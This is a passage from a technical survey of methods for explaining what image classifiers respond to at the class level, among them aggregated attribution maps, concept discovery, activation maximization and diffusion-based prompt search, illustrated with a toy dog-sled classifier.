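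The averages depend on how the program treats a region that is missing from some pictures. "Relative" aggregation ignores those pictures, while "absolute" aggregation counts the region as zero in them. Suppose half of a collection shows dog sled races and half shows sleds parked in snow without dogs. With the Grad-CAM values worked out earlier, a race gives the dogs 4, the sled 1 and each of ten snow cells 0.4, while a parked sled gives the sled 1 and the snow 0. The dogs therefore average 4 under relative aggregation and 2 under absolute, the sled averages 1, and the snow averages 0.2. Snow ranks last, partly because the formula divides by area, even though the classifier never predicts "dog sled" without it. The tables also record each region's total attribution, which would put snow level with dogs in the race pictures. Taking the absolute value also lets a region that counts strongly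 against the class rank as high as one that counts for it.

Hinns and Martens first applied the method to VGG-16, using 100 photographs each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. For Chihuahuas, the eyes ranked highest, followed by other parts of the face. They then trained a small network on pictures of people climbing, diving and so on, with each action nearly always in the same setting, and a second network on more varied pictures. The second network's maps gave more weight to the person and generally less to rock or water. Even so, the person ranked first in only one of the six tables, which covered three actions for each network.

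Their most informative experiment used a shortcut of known strength. They placed watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs, varying the share that carried one, and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebra pictures had it, but test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. At the extreme, a network classified every watermarked picture as a zebra and every picture without a watermark as a horse.

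This is good evidence that aggregated maps can expose a shortcut before accuracy does, but weaker evidence that a user would discover one unprompted. The researchers set the segmentation model to detect watermarks and computed the tables on test pictures that all carried one. An auditor who did not suspect a watermark might never ask for that region, and few pictures in an ordinary sample would contain it. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that wrong labels, undetected objects and regions of the wrong size reduce the method's value, and that choosing the regions requires expert oversight. For each of the ImageNet classes, they asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts and edited the lists. They also warn that absolute aggregation favours regions the segmentation model detects often and can obscure rare cases.

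### Attributing to internal units

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, attributed the class score to the units of the last internal layer instead of to pixels. Because the logit is a weighted sum of those units, each one contributes its activation times its weight. Averaging over pictures gives the importance of unit j for class i:

IVᵢⱼ = r̄ⱼ(i) × wᵢⱼ,

where r̄ⱼ(i) is the unit's mean activation over the training pictures that the network assigns to class i, and wᵢⱼ is its weight for that class. The importances of all the units add up to the average logit, apart from a constant.

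Suppose the toy classifier's last layer has one unit that computes sh, with weight 4, and another that computes k, with weight 1. There is no joint contribution to divide, because the interaction between snow and dogs happens inside the first unit. But the difficulty returns when someone has to describe what that unit responds to.

Singla and Feizi gave this job to workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the units of such networks often correspond to things people can recognise, and selected the five most important units for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For each unit, five workers saw the five pictures that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies of the pictures altered to increase its activation. The workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A unit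 counted as core if most workers chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious unit. The selection favoured classes with unusually high or low accuracy, so these proportions may not hold for ImageNet as a whole. The annotations of the five "dog sled" units that Carnemolla and colleagues examined come from this dataset.

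An interpretation based on five pictures can hold for many more. For each unit, Singla and Feizi collected the 65 pictures in the class's training set that activated it most, and asked workers to compare the five strongest with the five weakest. In 95% of cases, the interpretation of the strongest five also held for the weakest five. The resulting dataset marks core and spurious regions in 52,521 pictures, and researchers can test other classifiers by adding noise to either kind of region. For "drake", noise in any of the spurious regions lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%.

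The heatmaps are the weak point of the procedure. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered picture showed that the unit responded to the wires. From the heatmap alone, workers could easily have labeled the unit core. A unit that computes sh would be harder still to label, because its heatmap would cover dogs and snow together, while the workers had to choose between object and background. Pennisi and colleagues dispute some of the labels for similar reasons. Singla and Feizi themselves note that the method may miss cues with no location in the picture, such as a person's gender.

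### Discovering concepts

A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, so other methods search for patterns across many units. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) cuts crops from the pictures that a network assigns to a class and records their activations in a matrix A, with one row per crop. It then approximates A by a product UWᵀ of two smaller matrices without negative entries. Each column of W is a pattern of activation, called a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. People name a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If the crops for a concept look like a mixture, *CRAFT* repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, using the tenth of the crops that contain the most of that concept.

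Fel and colleagues select pictures by the network's label, not the true one, because summarizing only correct classifications could miss biases that show up in the mistakes. In one such mistake, a ResNet-50 labeled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap did not explain the error. CRAFT's separate maps for each concept highlighted "dirt" and "ski pants", and people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow.

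CRAFT ranks concepts by their total Sobol index. This is the share of the variation in the score that involves a given concept, alone or jointly with others, when the amounts of all the concepts vary at random. If snow, dogs and sled in the toy classifier are each present half the time, independently, the indices are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.08. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction between snow and dogs counts towards both. The ranking is right, but it doesn't show that snow raises the score only when dogs are present. When people predicted a network's answers on new pictures, CRAFT's explanations significantly improved their predictions in two of three tests.

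Attribution can also break a concept down into simpler ones. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) traces relevance backwards through one chosen unit to the units below it. In a VGG-16, a unit for "animal on branch" depended on lower-level units for feathers, threads or fur and for horizontal structures. This breakdown applies to one photograph of a bird (a bee-eater), and the unit may depend on different lower-level units in other photographs.

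Naming a concept from the patches where it is most active can fail in vision transformers, because self-attention combines information from distant parts of the picture. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, describe a feature of the CLIP image encoder that is most active at seemingly arbitrary places. They traced its activation back to the pixels that produced it and called the resulting map the instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF). The map highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so they named the feature "Three". To test iERF more widely, they added patches to a blank picture one at a time and measured how fast a feature's activation recovered. It generally recovered faster when they ordered the patches by iERF than when they ordered them by activation. Attribution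 seems to work well here for interpreting a feature that recurs across the dataset, which is a more modest task than explaining a class.

Kim and colleagues also connect concepts in successive layers of a ResNet-50 into a graph. For the house finch, "red" in a lower layer contributes to "bird chest" in a higher one. But the graph is a rough approximation, because the concepts capture only part of what the network computes. When activations were rebuilt from the concepts, the error was 37% to 69% of the true activations' size, depending on the layer.

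### Finding sets of concepts that settle a decision

A ranked list of concepts doesn't show which combinations produce the label. Bassan and colleagues use "sufficient reasons" to identify such combinations among input features, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased from the network's internal representation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For the toy classifier's full picture, snow and dogs together form the only abductive explanation, and each alone is a contrastive one.

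*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) computes minimal sufficient sets of internal units with a formal guarantee. The guarantee covers one picture at a time and requires activations with a fixed upper limit, which ordinary ReLU networks lack. Canizales and colleagues accept weaker guarantees and aim to explain whole groups of pictures.

The concepts come from a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words. CLIP's text encoder converts each word into a direction in its internal space, and a linear map connects that space to the network under study. The program searches for explanations of each picture, then counts how many pictures each explanation fits. The researchers applied this to three kinds of network, using everyday photographs and satellite images. The searches sometimes produced thousands of distinct explanations, but ten or fewer usually covered every picture in a group.

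To check that the common explanations did not depend on which pictures were sampled, Canizales and colleagues randomly split each group of pictures in two. They listed up to five of the most frequent explanations in each part, then divided the number that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. Two lists of five with four explanations in common would score 4/6, or 0.67. In most cases the most frequent explanations recurred, both for correct classifications and for errors. Given the number of possible explanations, such overlap is very unlikely to occur by chance.

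The test rules out sampling noise, but both parts share the same vocabulary, linear map and erasure procedure, so a mistake in any of these would appear in both. Explanations can also be very consistent without making sense. For a VGG-19 that classified satellite images, the concept "modest" was sufficient on its own for "annual crop" in 96% of the pictures, and "ghost" was sufficient in 86%.

The results also depend on the method of erasure. For a ResNet-18 and the class "car", erasing "civic" with one method changed the decision in 88% of the pictures. With another method, the most common contrastive explanation contained six concepts and covered 19% of the pictures. The abductive explanations also depend on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never overturns the prediction. In the researchers' trials, this held between 53% and 99% of the time, depending on the network and the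 class. They prove that the contrastive explanations do not need this assumption.

### What a collection of photographs leaves out

Weighting evidence by frequency suits a developer who wants to know how a classifier usually works, but it can hide a rare feature. If a unit adds 4 points to the "hummingbird" logit in the 15% or so of training pictures that show a feeder, and nothing in the rest, its average contribution is 0.6. A unit that adds 1 point in every picture would outrank it, and the feeder unit might miss the top five that Singla and Feizi show to workers, even if a feeder alone could trigger the label. Clustering handles rare evidence better, provided that the maps are distinctive enough to form their own group.

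Aggregating attribution maps cannot reveal a feature that none of the photographs contain. Suppose the toy classifier also gave 5 points for a red flag, but no photograph in the collection included one. The attributions for those photographs would be the same as before. The source tag is a real example, because it appeared distinctively on horse pictures. Maps of untagged cars could not have shown that adding the tag would make the classifier label a car as a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues learned this by making a picture of a tagged car, which the dataset did not contain.

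Using many attribution maps can get around the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, at least in simple cases. If a model has one feature, someone could plot the attributions for enough inputs and read off the slope. But the model's scores alone would provide everything in that plot, and a table of averages discards that information.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the maps share. Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so clustering ten thousand of its maps might mostly group the photographs by their outlines.

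Errors in the names of concepts are harder to detect, because a name can describe the pictures accurately without describing what the network computes. Canizales and colleagues tested some of their contrastive explanations by using a diffusion model to remove the named things from photographs, such as the sea and freight from pictures of ships. Erasing these concepts inside the network had changed its prediction, but the network gave 96% of the edited photographs the same class as before. The concepts also remained active in its representation of the edited pictures. Canizales and colleagues suggest that the network infers the missing things from context. Alternatively, the direction labelled "sea" may never have stood for the sea alone, since ships and water so often appear together.

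## Generating the inputs a class score prefers

A search over all possible images can find evidence missing from every available photograph, such as the red flag that added 5 points to the toy dog sled classifier's score. But the search can also produce images that nobody can interpret. Most of the methods below are designed to prevent this without specifying in advance what the image will show.

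### The objective and fooling images

Activation maximization looks for the image

x* = argmax S(x) − λR(x),

where S is the class score, R is a penalty on unrealistic images and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used, the sum of squared pixel values, is one choice of R.

Without a penalty, the search can find images that score highly for a class but look nothing like it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that people could not recognise but that well-performing networks classified with 99.99% confidence. One network classified an image of static as a lion. Gradient ascent found such images, and so did evolutionary algorithms, which mutate and select images without using gradients.

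A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every pixel has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the logit by 10, which multiplies the odds of the class by about 22,000. An image of static still looks like static to a person after this change. The classifier learned to separate kinds of photographs, and its training did not determine its output for other images.

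Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, express the problem in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | c) = log p(c | x) + log p(x) − log p(c).

The classifier gives only p(c | x), the probability of class c given image x. Finding a typical image of the class also requires p(x), which measures how plausible the image is regardless of its class. The penalty λR(x) stands in for −log p(x), and leaving it out amounts to treating all images as equally plausible. A penalty on squared pixel values corresponds to a Gaussian distribution centered on the average image, which describes photographs poorly.

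This analysis is also relevant to choosing which class score to maximise. Simonyan and colleagues got poor images when they maximised the softmax probability, and they blamed the other classes' logits. But the gradient of the probability contains the probability as a factor, so it nearly vanishes when a search starts from an image that the classifier rejects. The logarithm of the probability doesn't have this problem, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend it for theoretical and practical reasons.

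### Hand-made penalties and random transformations

Fooling images tend to contain a lot of fine, high-frequency pattern, so early methods suppressed it. Some researchers penalised total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and others blurred the image after every step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such measures and produced clearer images than earlier methods. However, blurring also removes real edges, which the network may respond to.

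Olah et al. (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argued that optimisation problems with standard solutions often limited the quality of the pictures. One solution is to search over the image's Fourier spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves, and to scale up the coarse waves so that the search favours them. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently pushes towards it. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random during the search and maximise the average score, E[S(τ(x))], where τ is a random transformation. This favours features such as a dog's face, which still raises the score after moving a few pixels, over fragile patterns of static that lose their effect.

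These methods are still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies random transformations because a plain search often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples. *SALVE* (2025) combines such transformations with penalties on pixel size and total variation, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) searches in Fourier space. Both *SALVE* and the 2026 paper visualise features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

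The standard techniques were not enough for class scores in large networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that Olah's method needed at least a dozen transformations to work on networks like VGG and failed on modern ones however many they added. For a vision transformer, the average spectrum of the images the method generated for all 1,000 ImageNet classes had far more high-frequency energy than that of real photographs.

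### Searching a generator's code

Researchers can also replace the hand-made penalty with a network trained to generate images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a code y into an image. To train G, they passed each photograph through part of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and recorded the activations of one internal layer as the code. G was trained to reconstruct the photograph from this code. The training rewarded images that matched the original in their pixels and in the features CaffeNet computes, and that a second network could not tell from real photographs.

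To visualise a class, the method, known as DGN-AM, keeps both the generator and the classifier fixed and searches for

ŷ = argmax S(G(y)) − λ‖y‖.

Each step computes the class score of the current image, passes the gradient back through the classifier to the pixels and then through the generator to the code, and adjusts the code. Keeping each entry of the code within a range typical of real photographs noticeably improved the images. They were far more realistic than those of earlier methods, and the same generator worked for a classifier of scenes that the generator had not seen in training. Image quality fell when the classifier's architecture differed from CaffeNet's.

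If the generator can draw only realistic pictures, their realism isn't evidence about what the classifier has learned. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. To make the copies, they shuffled the quarters of each image for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another and blurred the images for the third. The unchanged generator produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred pictures for the altered classes and normal pictures for the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the layout, colours and sharpness come at least partly from the classifier. It doesn't show whether a particular object in a picture also does, which a later section discusses.

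The choice between logit and probability also affects how well the pictures distinguish similar classes. When the researchers maximised logits, some pairs of classes produced very similar pictures, and those for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable. In preliminary trials, maximising the probability gave distinct patterns for the two elephants. Features that a class shares with similar classes can raise its logit, whereas maximising its probability favours features that set it apart.

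The researchers also synthesised videos for a network that recognises human activities. The frames did not flow smoothly into one another, which suggested that the network did not use their order. To test this, they shuffled the frames of a real video, and its classification barely changed.

### Sampling instead of seeking one maximum

DGN-AM tends to return nearly the same picture from every starting point. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept producing a close-up of a flower against a green background. The nine training photographs with the highest scores look similar, but a random selection of cardoon photographs is far more varied.

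Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN) draw samples from the images that fit a class. The best version repeats this update of the code h:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁(R(hₜ) − hₜ) + ε₂ ∂log p(c | G(hₜ))/∂hₜ + N(0, ε₃²).

The first added term moves the code towards codes of ordinary images. Here R is a network that reconstructs codes, not a penalty. It runs the generator on a code and passes the resulting image back through the encoder. If this network has learned to remove small amounts of noise, the difference R(h) − h points towards more probable codes and approximates the gradient of log p(h). The second term moves the code towards images that the classifier assigns to class c with more confidence. The third adds random noise so that the process moves among different images of the class instead of stopping at one.

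Earlier methods are special cases. Setting (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (0, 1, 0) in pixel space gives the unconstrained search that produces fooling images. Penalizing squared pixel values corresponds to (λ, 1, 0) with a Gaussian p(x), and DGN-AM applies the same settings to codes instead of pixels.

With the toy classifier without the flag, sampling can reveal more than maximization. Suppose the rival answer has a constant logit of 3 and all eight combinations of snow, dogs and sled are equally plausible. Maximization always produces the picture with all three. A sampler would show that picture 42% of the time and snow and dogs without a sled 35% of the time, so an observer could learn that the classifier doesn't need the sled. But if the generator rarely draws a dog team in snow without a sled, such pictures will also be rare among the samples.

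In practice, PPGN is only loosely a sampler. A correct sampler would tie the amount of noise to the step size and reject some steps. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the rejection step, tuned the three terms separately and got the best pictures with ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and almost no noise (ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷). The pictures are diverse, but the share that contains a given feature does not estimate how often that feature occurs in the class.

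The diversity is still useful. Earlier work had described one internal unit as a face detector, but the images PPGN produced for it included human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. A single best image would have supported that description without showing the windows.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Diffusion models can generate a wider range of scenes than these generators. The simplest way to steer one is to add the gradient of the class score at every denoising step, much as PPGN does. However, an ordinary classifier is not trained on the partly denoised images at intermediate steps.

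*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) avoids this by scoring only the finished image. The method uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with a procedure that adds no randomness after the start, so the initial noise and the text conditioning at each step fully determine the final image. It generates an image, computes the classifier's response, and passes the gradient back through every denoising step to the initial noise and the conditioning. It then adjusts both and generates the image again. Storing all the intermediate results would need too much memory, so the method recomputes them as required.

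The method can maximise any quantity that has a gradient. Augustin and colleagues did not use it simply to maximise a class score. One of their objectives is the disagreement between two classifiers f and g:

max p_f(c | x) − p_g(c | x).

The search starts from an image the diffusion model generated from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. For a classifier that accepts stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", a picture of a steel bridge doesn't help with this objective, because both classifiers accept it.

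Comparing a conventional ImageNet classifier with one based on CLIP, which assigns the class whose name best matches the picture, on generated images exposed several errors in the CLIP classifier. It labelled waffles "waffle iron", an ordinary spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon", and a picture of outer space with the words "space bar" in front of it "space bar". It made the same mistakes on some similar real photographs, and it labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge". The evidence for these particular errors is strong because real photographs confirm what the generated images suggested.

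Finding the picture on which two classifiers disagree most can also reveal a rule that the highest-scoring picture does not show. If f is the toy classifier and g is one that does require a sled, that picture has snow and dogs but no sled. It reveals f's spurious rule, provided that g does not share it.

The starting prompt still limits the search. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that describing images in a prompt loses information, although little is lost for class scores because the prompt can name the class. It proposes another diffusion method, EnergyDPS, to avoid the loss for internal units, which have no ready-made names.

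### Synthesis without a separate generator

Fel and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CRAFT, object to learned generators because nobody can separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's. Their method, MACO, returns to the Fourier spectrum. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which measures its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases:

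φ* = argmax E[S(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))],

where r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ the phases, and F⁻¹ converts a spectrum back into an image. The search cannot add extra high-frequency energy, and it needs no weight λ. The choice to vary phase rests on experiments which found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Only two random transformations remain: adding noise and cropping to about a quarter of the image.

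In one study, 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which would activate a given class more strongly. They answered better when shown MACO pictures than when shown pictures made by Olah's method, which did not help significantly more than no pictures. These results are better evidence for MACO than realism alone, because participants had to predict the network's behaviour.

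But making the images more realistic lowers their class scores. Removing the random transformations and a final masking step from MACO raised the average logit from 5.1 to 11.7 and made the images less like real ones. The images MACO normally produces are therefore far from the highest-scoring ones. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that exposing a spurious feature may require images whose spectrum differs from that of natural photographs, and MACO excludes such images.

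Adversarial training is another way to avoid fooling images. A program makes the small change to each training picture that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier learns to classify the altered picture correctly. The linear classifier described earlier would fail this training, since a change of 0.1 per pixel can move its logit by 10. A classifier made robust by this training has to rely on patterns that small changes cannot create, so following its gradient tends to produce visible features of the class. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns appear less often with robust models. In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built an image synthesis method on a single robust classifier.

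Pictures generated from a robust classifier are a poor guide to what a standard one has learned, though. When Augustin and colleagues searched for images that a robust vision transformer accepts and a standard one rejects, they got objects with the right shape but smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The standard network gave these images zero confidence. Robust training evidently makes a network depend more on shape and less on texture.

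### Matching real features

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out that maximizing a score favors repetition, because ten dog faces can activate a unit more than one face does. Their method, *VITAL*, instead looks for an image whose internal activations are distributed like those of real photographs. To visualize a class, it uses a random selection of photographs from that class as references. For each channel in a few chosen layers, it sorts the activations from the generated image and from the reference photographs, compares the sorted lists, and adjusts the image to reduce the differences. An image with too many dog faces has too many high activations, so the adjustments reduce them.

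VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP identified the intended class in 67% of the images VITAL generated for a ResNet-50, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. When 58 participants described the images in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL's were closest to the true class names.

The ResNet-50 itself assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's images but only 29% of MACO's, even though MACO maximises that class's logit. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a ResNetV2. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, so MACO may be sensitive to its settings.

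VITAL's recognisable images are weak evidence about the class score, because the basic method for classes does not use that score. It reproduces features that the network's layers detect in photographs of the class, whether or not the final layer gives them any weight. If spectators appear in every dog sled photograph, VITAL may draw spectators even if they do not affect the class score. Görgün and colleagues address this problem for internal units by weighting each activation by its relevance, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. They also tried this weighting on classes, but it makes the picture depend on an attribution method. VITAL is also unlikely to find the red flag, because it copies the statistics of real photographs.

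### Graph classifiers

Some classifiers take graphs as input, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. An edge is either present or absent, so a program cannot adjust it gradually by following a gradient. In *XGNN* (2020), Yuan, Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a generator that builds a graph one edge at a time. They rewarded edges that raised the class probability and penalised violations of rules such as the limit on how many bonds an atom can form. They called this a "model-level" explanation, in contrast to "example-level" explanations, which the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls "instance-level". For a classifier of mutagenic molecules, the generated graphs often contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups, which chemists associate with mutagenicity. Graphs for the non-mutagenic class often contained chlorine, but when the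 generator had to start from a chlorine atom, it still found graphs that the classifier called mutagenic. *GIN-Graph* (2025) replaces the step-by-step generator with a generative adversarial network and discards graphs that fail a validity check. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) notes that few class-level methods for graphs exist. *GCFX* (2026) generates counterfactual graphs, then selects a small, varied set that accounts for as many of the original graphs as possible.

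### What preferred images show about a class

If a classifier assigns the class label to a generated picture, the picture's contents are together enough for that label. A picture that contains nothing belonging to the class, such as the patterned wood for "padlock", directly demonstrates a spurious feature. The method needs no photographs of the class, so it also works when the training data are unavailable.

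A generated picture does not show how often the evidence occurs in real photographs. With the red flag added, the toy classifier's score is 4sh + k + 5f, where f is 1 if a flag is present, and the highest-scoring picture contains every feature and scores 10. That picture is the same whether flags appear in half of all real photographs or in none. A developer deciding what to fix first would still need to count how many real photographs contain flags.

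A synthesised picture also doesn't show which parts are necessary. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture synthesised for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the network responds to grass. This is reasonable, provided that the generator doesn't add grass under every mower, but the network may respond to grass without requiring it. In the picture that scores 10, removing any single element leaves a score of at least 5, above the threshold of 3, so no single element is necessary. Only further tests with parts removed would show this.

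The same picture does not show that an image can qualify as a dog sled in two separate ways. A flag alone scores 5, and snow and dogs alone score 4, but the highest-scoring picture contains all three. Simonyan and colleagues noticed something similar in their first pictures, where several aspects of a class appeared in a single image.

The variety of a class's training photographs also affects its generated picture. DGN-AM generated a whole table lamp but only part of a school bus. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31% of the training photographs of table lamps showed the object in a standard view, compared with 2% for school buses. They moved the standard views of five such classes, including the school bus, into new classes and trained another network. The pictures for the new classes showed whole objects. A fragmentary picture may therefore reflect varied training photographs rather than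 a failure to learn the object's shape.

The researcher's choices also influence the result. Nguyen and colleagues chose the DGN-AM settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated its unit. Choosing for looks may therefore discard strange images that the classifier scores just as highly, including some that would reveal a shortcut. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies activation maximization to a classifier of tissue images. It warns that the pictures depend on the network, the layer and the search settings, and should not be read as faithful reconstructions of how the network decides. To save computing time, the study made pictures for only one of its five trained models. Repeating the search on the other four would have shown which features were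 peculiar to that model.

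## Searching text prompts for what a class responds to

A single synthesised picture doesn't show which of its contents the classifier needs, so some methods search over text prompts instead of pictures. If a prompt makes a text-to-image model produce many different pictures and the classifier assigns them all to the class, the prompt probably captures something they share. A prompt made of ordinary words is also a description that people can read.

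A research group at the University of Catania has developed a series of methods based on this idea. DiffExplainer searches over the numbers that represent a prompt. DEXTER searches over real words, and UNBOX does the same without access to the classifier's gradients.

### Optimising a prompt instead of a picture

A text-to-image model represents each word of a prompt as a vector, and the vectors together guide the denoising. DiffExplainer, from Pennisi and colleagues, can keep some words fixed, such as "a picture of", and treats one or more further vectors as free variables. These vectors, known as a soft prompt, need not correspond to any word in the dictionary. The search looks for

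t* = argmin E[−log p(c | G(z, t))],

where t is the prompt, z is the random noise that the diffusion model starts from, G(z, t) is the finished picture, and the expectation is over z. Each step draws fresh noise, generates a picture, computes the loss and passes the gradient back through the classifier and the diffusion model to the free vectors. An ordinary diffusion model may need hundreds of denoising steps per picture, so the researchers used a faster variant that needs fewer than ten.

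Using fresh noise during the search makes the result apply to the class rather than to one picture. If the noise stays the same, the soft prompt adapts to it and can no longer produce varied pictures from other noise. DiG-IN's search ends in a single image, whereas a user of DiffExplainer can keep generating pictures from the finished prompt and see what recurs.

For CaffeNet, the pictures generated for "dog sled" contained dogs, snow and trees but no sled. Those for "bee" showed flowers, and those for "flagpole" showed the US flag. The GAN-based method of Nguyen and colleagues generated bees for the same classifier. Pennisi and colleagues argue that this method can hide biases because it generates only what its own training images contained.

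The missing sled is informative because the search is meant to lower the loss, and a sled can help do that. If the toy classifier's rival answer again has a constant logit of 3, adding a sled to a picture of snow and dogs lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. If a search leaves the sled out, then either the sled adds little to the score or the search has stopped too soon. Pennisi and colleagues report that the search does sometimes get stuck and produce unclear pictures, and that the outcome can depend on the random seed.

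The prompt's fixed words can limit the search to one kind of feature. Starting with "a texture of" or "a shape of" yields the textures or shapes that most raise the class score. To test the method on a known bias, the researchers trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces in which each age band came from a single ethnic group. People in their twenties were East Asian, for example, and people in their sixties were White. The generated pictures reproduced these pairings. This result is reassuring, although the planted bias was extreme and the evidence consists of example pictures rather than measurements.

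### A rule for calling a feature spurious

Pennisi and colleagues also wanted to replace the crowd workers who had labelled internal units as core or spurious in Salient ImageNet, the dataset that Singla and Feizi built. Their program takes the five most important units for a class. For each unit j, it searches for a prompt that minimises

−log p(c | x) − aⱼ(x),

where x is the generated picture and aⱼ is the unit's activation. It then generates ten pictures from the finished prompt, and a segmentation model outlines anything in them that matches the class name. If the outlined area makes up, on average, at least a fraction δ of the picture, the program labels the unit core. Otherwise it labels the unit spurious. For two "marmot" units whose heatmaps had pointed to rocks, for example, the generated pictures showed rocks.

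The class term −log p(c | x) is included because several classes share each unit. Without it, the picture for a good marmot unit might show another furry animal, and the segmentation model would find no marmot.

The researchers compared the program's labels with human labels for 90 classes, 15 for each number of spurious units from zero to five. For living things, the labels agreed more than 80% of the time when annotators had marked all five units core or all five spurious. Agreement was also high for inanimate objects. It fell to about 50% for classes with a mixture of core and spurious units.

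Pennisi and colleagues blame the annotations, because the heatmaps shown to the workers often highlight several things at once. Some of the annotations may well be wrong, but a coin toss would also agree with them 50% of the time. Annotation errors alone could explain this figure only if the human labels were nearly worthless in mixed classes but mostly right in the others.

Another possible explanation is the program's class term, which is the same for all five units. If it dominates the search, the five sets of pictures will look alike and all five units will get the same label. That could produce high agreement in classes where the annotators also gave all five units the same label. In the mixed classes, half of the units are spurious, so giving every unit the same label would match the annotators about half the time. Measuring how similar the pictures are across units of the same class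 would help decide between the two explanations.

The segmentation step can also fail. DiffExplainer's picture for "ostrich" emphasised the legs, which belong to the bird but might not match the word "ostrich". A small object such as a hockey puck could fall below the threshold even in a picture that clearly shows it.

### From vectors to words

People can't read a soft prompt. Pennisi and colleagues tried forcing one of its vectors to match a real word, and for the class "bee" they got "a picture of flower cluster". DEXTER, from Carnemolla and colleagues, extends this to several words at once.

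DEXTER starts from a sentence with up to six blanks, of the form "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills them in. On its own, BERT would fill the blanks with words that are likely in ordinary English, so DEXTER places a learned vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence to influence the choice. The search adjusts only this vector. At each step, BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability for each blank. Gumbel-softmax then samples one word per blank from these probabilities while still allowing gradients to pass through. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the completed sentence, and the classifier scores the picture.

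For a single class, the loss is

L = −log p(c | x) − Σᵢ log sᵢ(yᵢ),

where sᵢ(w) is BERT's probability for word w in blank i, and yᵢ is the word with the best record in that blank so far. The part that depends on the classifier is the same as in DiffExplainer. Carnemolla and colleagues added the sum over blanks because the gradient that reached the learned vector through the classifier, the diffusion model and BERT was too weak, and the search was slow or failed to converge. The sum rewards BERT for repeating words that have worked. To stop one lucky picture from promoting a poor word, DEXTER judges each word by its average loss over all the steps in which BERT chose it. In one run for "patio", the best word changed from "head" to "window", then "courtyard", and finally "patio".

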